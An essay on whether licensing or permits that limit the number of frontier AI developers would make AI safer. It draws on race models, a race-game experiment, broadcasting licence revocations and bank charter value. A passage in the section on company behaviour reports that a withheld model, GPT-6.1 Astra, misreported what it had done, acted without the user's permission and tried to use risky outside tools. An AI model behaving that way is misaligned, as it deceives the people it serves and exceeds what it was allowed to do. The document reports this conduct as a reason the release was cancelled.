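Permits that reduce the number of leading developers might still make AI safer. The remaining developers would have fewer rivals to race against, and each would hold a permit it could lose. Economists have modelled the effect of fewer rivals in detail but have little evidence on it from AI companies. Broadcasting and banking have much longer records of how firms behave when they hold a valuable licence.

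### Fewer teams in the race

Much of the later work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report later published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

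In the model, µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. If µ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. When µ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1.

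| µ | Teams | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

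A permit scheme that published each developer's capabilities might also make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work that found information makes races safer, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

In the model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to 1. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent if the lead is 0.3 and 20 percent if it is 0.8. Permits that held back the second-placed developer would therefore raise safety even if no developer left the race. This is an argument for entrenchment, but it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies release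 powerful models every few months, and a model from the third-placed company could also do serious harm.

### When dearer compute helps

A permit price acts like a rise in the price of compute, which is what Jensen and colleagues studied. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

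Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponents α and β show how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and θ shows how much harder it is to make a better model safe. Developers compete for a fixed prize, with chances of winning that depend on their relative performance, and a disaster hurts all of them.

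Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and found that, for identical developers, more expensive compute raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer starts with odds of 9, and a permit price makes each developer halve both uses of compute.

| θ | Odds against disaster after the cut | Developer's chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 11.7%, up from 10% |
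| 1 | 9.0 | 10%, unchanged |
| 2 | 12.7 | 7.3%, down from 10% |

If better models are much harder to make safe, a permit price helps because it holds back performance more than safety work. If they are only slightly harder, the price mostly makes safety work more expensive. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harder they are (θ). Jensen and colleagues mention a finding that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which suggests a low value. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests a higher one, but one model is not enough to establish this.

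A scheme might also make compute cheaper for one developer than for others, for example by giving it more free permits as it expands. In the model, a moderate advantage often lowers safety, because the favoured developer spends more on performance and its rivals cut back on safety to keep up. A very large advantage makes disaster almost impossible, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer stops worrying about them. Partial entrenchment could therefore be more dangerous than either open competition or a near-monopoly.

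The result for a near-monopoly depends on a fixed prize. If the leader profits from a better model even without rivals, it will keep spending on performance, as companies that sell AI presumably would. Jensen and colleagues also assume that no developers enter or exit, and they checked their results at selected values instead of proving them.

Subsidising the developer that fears disasters more can also backfire. The subsidy may frighten its less cautious rival into cutting corners, and the first developer's extra safety spending may not make up for that. Christoph's risk-weighted permits avoid some of this problem because they reward measured safeguards, which a reckless developer could adopt to earn the discount.

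### A smaller field or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of removing a competitor and of binding all competitors to a rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning the market, but it bears only part of the extra risk because a catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's business.

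| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

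The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the levels are not forecasts, and the differences between the rows are more useful. Going from three laboratories to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while the common rule removes 69. Even a rule that allows only a year's delay reduces risk slightly more than losing a competitor does. The rule in the model maximises the laboratories' joint profits, so they would all gain from it, but each would break it if it could.

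In these results, permits do more good when they enforce a speed limit than when they reduce the number of developers. Conditions that cover only safety work do less. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster. Gan criticises the White House Accord because it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its speed.

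Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can read what they publish too. But a licence that discouraged publication would remove one of the few things that reduce the reward for speed.

Gan gives each added laboratory its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divide a fixed total among the firms. They also find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. Their assumption better fits a binding cap on compute, where chips refused to one company would go to the others.

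Their model complicates the case for a cap, though. Above a critical number of firms, developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) even though reaching it would leave them worse off on average. A rival's catastrophe would harm them anyway, so they may as well try to win. Additional resources then make disaster more likely, whereas with fewer firms they make it less likely, because each firm spends some of them on safety.

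A cap that limited compute and also drove firms out could therefore reduce risk at first but increase it later. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remained, so that they could afford both safety and new capabilities. A government that auctioned a small number of permits would instead take money from the remaining firms.

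These models all assume a large reward for being first. Competition can instead push firms towards safety when customers won't buy an unsafe product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have to be both capable and safe to sell. The models are therefore most relevant to dangers that customers don't notice or that fall on other people.

### How people and companies have behaved

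In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

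The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful. They found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

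A short game is weak evidence about large companies, and an unplanned analysis is more likely to turn up a pattern by chance. Still, the result suggests that permits that widen the gap between developers might make the leader more careful and the others less so. It also gives some reason to doubt that a heavier penalty, such as losing a more valuable licence, always changes behaviour.

The clearest recent example of restraint by a company did not involve a permit. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model did worse than its predecessor on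 deception, sometimes misreporting what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools even when that was risky.

OpenAI had been moving quickly until then, launching GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its rivals kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, the same month.

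OpenAI's decision to hold back the model counts against the strongest version of the argument that competition destroys safety, since a simple race model would predict that the company would release it anyway. But OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or acts without permission, and they would have noticed these faults. The company had also been under pressure since the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, tied the pace of the company's work to new safeguards after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might cross OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all said they wanted the industry to slow down.

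The delay was also short. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two evenly matched firms that pause when their AI systems are only slightly more capable than is safe, but race when the systems are far beyond that point. OpenAI's decision fits the first case. Firms in this model cannot see a rival's newest work until the rival releases it, so inspectors who could confirm that a competitor was waiting might make a pause easier to keep. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, more information increases the danger.

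Competition puts pressure on even companies that want to be careful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to faster rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A permit condition that applied to every developer would protect a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, at least within the same country.

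Companies could also agree on common limits themselves, but they worry about antitrust law. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that regulators might treat an agreement to pause as a restriction on output, and that even joint safety work may look suspicious. If the government imposed the limit as a permit condition, the companies would not need an agreement with each other, however many held permits.

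### Whether broadcasters feared losing their licences

American broadcasters held licences that were free, scarce and valuable. Until 1981 they had to renew them every three years, and anyone could apply for the same frequency at renewal. If the threat of losing a valuable licence disciplines its holder, it should have disciplined these broadcasters.

The FCC weakened the threat of losing a licence by favouring existing licensees. In 1951 it renewed the licence of WBAL, a Baltimore radio station owned by the Hearst newspaper company, although the challenger did better on the criteria for new licences, such as local ownership and independence from other media. The FCC reasoned that a station's record was a better guide than a newcomer's promises. This was sensible, because applicants often exaggerated, but it meant that a station with an ordinary record had little risk of losing its licence.

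The presumption seemed to collapse in January 1969, when the FCC refused to renew the licence of WHDH, a Boston television station that belonged to the owner of the *Herald Traveler* newspaper. The station had to shut down in March 1972, and the owner, which had relied on its profits, sold the newspaper within months. The new licensee, Boston Broadcasters, sold its station for $220 million ten years later, which shows how much the old owner had lost.

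However, the FCC had never given WHDH a normal licence, only a four-month one, because the station's president had met the FCC's chairman privately while the original application was pending. Broadcasters were alarmed anyway. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill to stop the FCC from considering a challenger unless it had first decided not to renew the existing licence. The FCC announced a similar policy in 1970, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down the following year.

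Other stations did lose their licences, but usually after long and unusual cases.

| Station or owner | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| WLBT, Jackson, Mississippi | Discrimination against Black viewers in its programmes | The FCC renewed the licence twice, and a court overturned the second renewal in 1969 |
| WHDH-TV, Boston | Private contacts with the FCC's chairman, and ownership of a newspaper | Lost the licence in 1972 |
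| RKO General, Boston | Hid an investigation of its parent company from the FCC | Lost the licence in 1982, after a challenge that began in 1969 |
| RKO General, other stations | Dishonesty, including false financial reports | Sold the stations, mostly at a profit |

The case of RKO General, owned by the tyre maker General Tire, is the best test of whether officials will punish a large licensee. In 1980 the FCC voted four to three to take away its television licences in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston decision. In 1982 Congress passed a law that let a station keep its licence if it moved to a state without a commercial VHF station, and RKO moved its New York station a few miles to New Jersey. It later sold that station for $387 million.

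In 1987 an administrative law judge found RKO unfit to hold any licence. The FCC normally stopped a licensee under investigation from selling its station, because the licensee would keep the proceeds. It made an exception for RKO, partly to end cases that had lasted more than twenty years. Disney bought RKO's Los Angeles station for about $324 million, of which RKO kept roughly two-thirds and a rival applicant got most of the rest. If developers could sell their chip permits before a regulator acted, the threat of losing them would be similarly weak.

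Overall, stations rarely lost their licences. Weiss, Ostroff and Clift (1980), in *Station License Revocations and Denials of Renewal, 1970–78*, counted 64 stations that lost a licence in those nine years. Most were small radio stations, and misleading the FCC was a common reason for the loss. The FCC handled about 25,000 renewals in that time, based on roughly 8,500 stations with three-year licences, so it took away about one licence for every 400 renewals. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit observed, with some sarcasm, that the FCC had never found a television licensee that deserved to lose a comparison with a challenger.

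The same court accepted the FCC's defence of the practice, that a company will invest more in good service if it expects to keep its licence. Similarly, an AI developer that might lose its permit in three years has a reason to behave well, but also a reason to avoid slow investments such as long-term safety research.

Whether the threat of losing a permit works depends on the permit's value and the chance of losing it. Suppose a permit brings its holder $9 billion a year in scarcity rent, as in the earlier example of a million H100-equivalents, and has five years left. Losing it would cost $45 billion. A developer that could save $1 billion by neglecting safety would be deterred if neglect raised its chance of losing the permit by more than about 2.2 percentage points. If the chance rose by only one in 400, the expected loss would be about $110 million and neglect would pay. A company that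 actually misbehaved would face a higher chance than the average for all broadcasters, but the example shows that even a valuable permit deters little if the regulator is unlikely to take it away.

Some challengers filed applications to be paid to withdraw them, and in 1989 the FCC restricted those payments. In 1996 Congress ended competing applications at renewal and allowed licence terms of up to eight years. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It can consider another applicant only after refusing renewal.

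It is hard to say how much the threat of losing a licence improved broadcasting before 1996. Stations kept records of their public-affairs programmes and consulted local leaders, but this may have helped them defend their licences more than it served their audiences. The threat did affect how stations treated politicians. Hazlett thought that worry about licences kept broadcasters from offending them. A permit that officials can easily withdraw may make a developer more careful about whatever those officials care about, which need not be safety.

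### Banks with valuable charters

The theory that a valuable licence makes its holder careful is best known from banking, where the licence to operate is called a charter. Suppose a bank's depositors are insured, its safe loans earn 4, and its risky loans earn 20 half the time and bankrupt it the other half. The insurer bears the losses if the bank fails, so the owners will choose the risky loans, which earn them 10 on average. If bankruptcy also costs them a charter worth more than 12, they will choose the safe loans.

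Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to help explain the wave of US bank failures in the 1980s. State and federal governments had relaxed rules that limited competition between banks, which made bank charters less valuable. Keeley compared the stock-market value of large bank holding companies with the book value of their assets, on the theory that investors pay more for banks with market power. Banks with higher market values relative to book value held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were less likely to fail.

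Good managers can also raise a bank's market value and reduce its risks, so part of the link between the two may not come from competition. Keeley partly dealt with this by using changes in state banking laws, which affected competition regardless of how good a bank's managers were.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that competition can instead make banks safer, because borrowers also choose how much risk to take. A bank with little competition charges higher interest on loans. This leaves borrowers with less to gain from safe projects, so they choose riskier ones and default more often.

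Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower rates also reduce the income a bank earns from the borrowers who do repay. Suppose a bank lends 100 and owes its depositors 98. If it charges 10 percent and a tenth of its borrowers pay nothing back, it collects 99 and survives. If competition cuts the interest rate to 4 percent and defaults to 6 percent, it collects less than 98 and fails, even though its borrowers are safer. They concluded that the risk of failure tends to fall as competition increases from a low level, then rise once there are many banks.

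*How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013) tested the theories on Spanish banks. The results supported the curve that Martinez-Miera and Repullo predicted when competition was measured by concentration, but gave more support to Keeley's theory when it was measured directly by market power in lending. The effect of competition therefore depends on where an industry starts, and nobody knows where frontier AI lies on such a curve.

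AI customers could act like the borrowers. If permits let the leaders charge more, some businesses would turn to cheaper models from unlicensed or foreign developers, which might have weaker safeguards. Others would pay the higher price and spend less on testing their own products. The leaders might become more careful while AI use overall became riskier. But a developer with comfortable profits can more easily afford to shelve a model, as OpenAI did.

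Charter value also works differently in banking and AI. A bank that fails because of the risks it took normally loses its charter as a direct result, but an AI developer whose risks cause harm keeps its permit unless officials act. In a catastrophe of the kind in Gan's model, the developer would lose everything with or without a permit, so the threat of losing the permit would not deter it further. That threat is therefore most useful against things an inspector can find earlier, such as skipped tests, stolen models or false reports. Similarly, the FCC found it easier to punish broadcasting stations for lying than for bad programmes. But a regulator that punished developers for poor test results, rather than for concealing them, would encourage them to test less.

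Permits can make developers more careful even if the government gives one to every company that qualifies, because a profitable company has a lot to lose if it can no longer train models. A cap on the number of permits adds scarcity rent to the potential loss. But it also leaves fewer companies that could replace one that lost its permit, which makes officials more reluctant to revoke a permit.

### Easier to supervise, harder to punish

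A government can inspect five companies more closely than fifty. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the European Union's rules for the most powerful models implicitly rely on there being only a few leading companies to track. Improving models through ever larger training runs took so much compute that only large firms could do it, and those firms could best bear the cost of regulation. Caputo warns that newer methods, which improve a model's reasoning without a larger initial training run, could bring in many more developers and make supervision harder.

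On this view, supervisors need a small field of developers, which permits could preserve. Officials could then place inspectors inside each company, learn its systems and notice when its practices slipped. But the argument for having few developers holds only up to a point. *Should there be just one western AGI project* considers the extreme case, in which the United States and its allies merge their efforts. A single project would end the race among Western companies, though China might speed up in response. It would also concentrate power and remove the checks that come from having rival companies. A supervisor would have no other developer to compare it with.

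A small group of firms can also influence its supervisors more easily, because the firms share the same interests, can organise easily and each have more to gain from a favourable decision. WLBT kept its licence until judges intervened, although viewers had complained for years about its treatment of Black people. Congress rescued RKO's New York station, and Pastore introduced his bill only a few months after WHDH's defeat. This fits Wheeler's view that licensed broadcasters shed their duties and kept their protection. Capture was incomplete, since some broadcasters did lose their licences, but outsiders such as churches, rival applicants and courts had to force several of those losses. Chip permit rules would lack that safeguard if they gave outsiders no right to see the evidence or appeal.

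A company can also become too important to punish, even if its supervisors are honest. In 1984 the American government rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, and the official in charge of national banks told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest fail. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it. A conviction could have cost the bank its American charter, and prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting because they were worried about the effect on the financial system. The charter's value should have strengthened the threat of losing it, but it also made officials unwilling to carry out that threat.

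Severe punishment can also reduce the number of firms, making the next offender harder to punish. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its licences to audit public companies in 2002, after a conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. That left four large audit firms instead of five. When prosecutors caught one of the four, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they accepted $456 million in 2005 and let it stay in business. If a government withdrew a permit from one of five frontier developers, only four would be left when it next had to decide whether to withdraw one.

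OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes common safety standards and also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Regulators need competition too, because a threat to revoke a developer's permit is credible only if another company can take over. When the Boston television station WHDH lost its license, viewers hardly noticed, because Boston Broadcasters was ready to start on the same channel. Businesses that had built their software around one developer's models would find it much harder to switch overnight.

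Smaller penalties would be easier to carry out. Since 1960 the FCC has been able to fine a station or renew its licence for a short period instead of a full term. A regulator of compute could bar a developer from starting new training runs but let it keep serving customers, or take away a tenth of its permits and auction them to its competitors. Losing the permits would cost the developer money without putting it out of business, and would give its competitors more room to grow.
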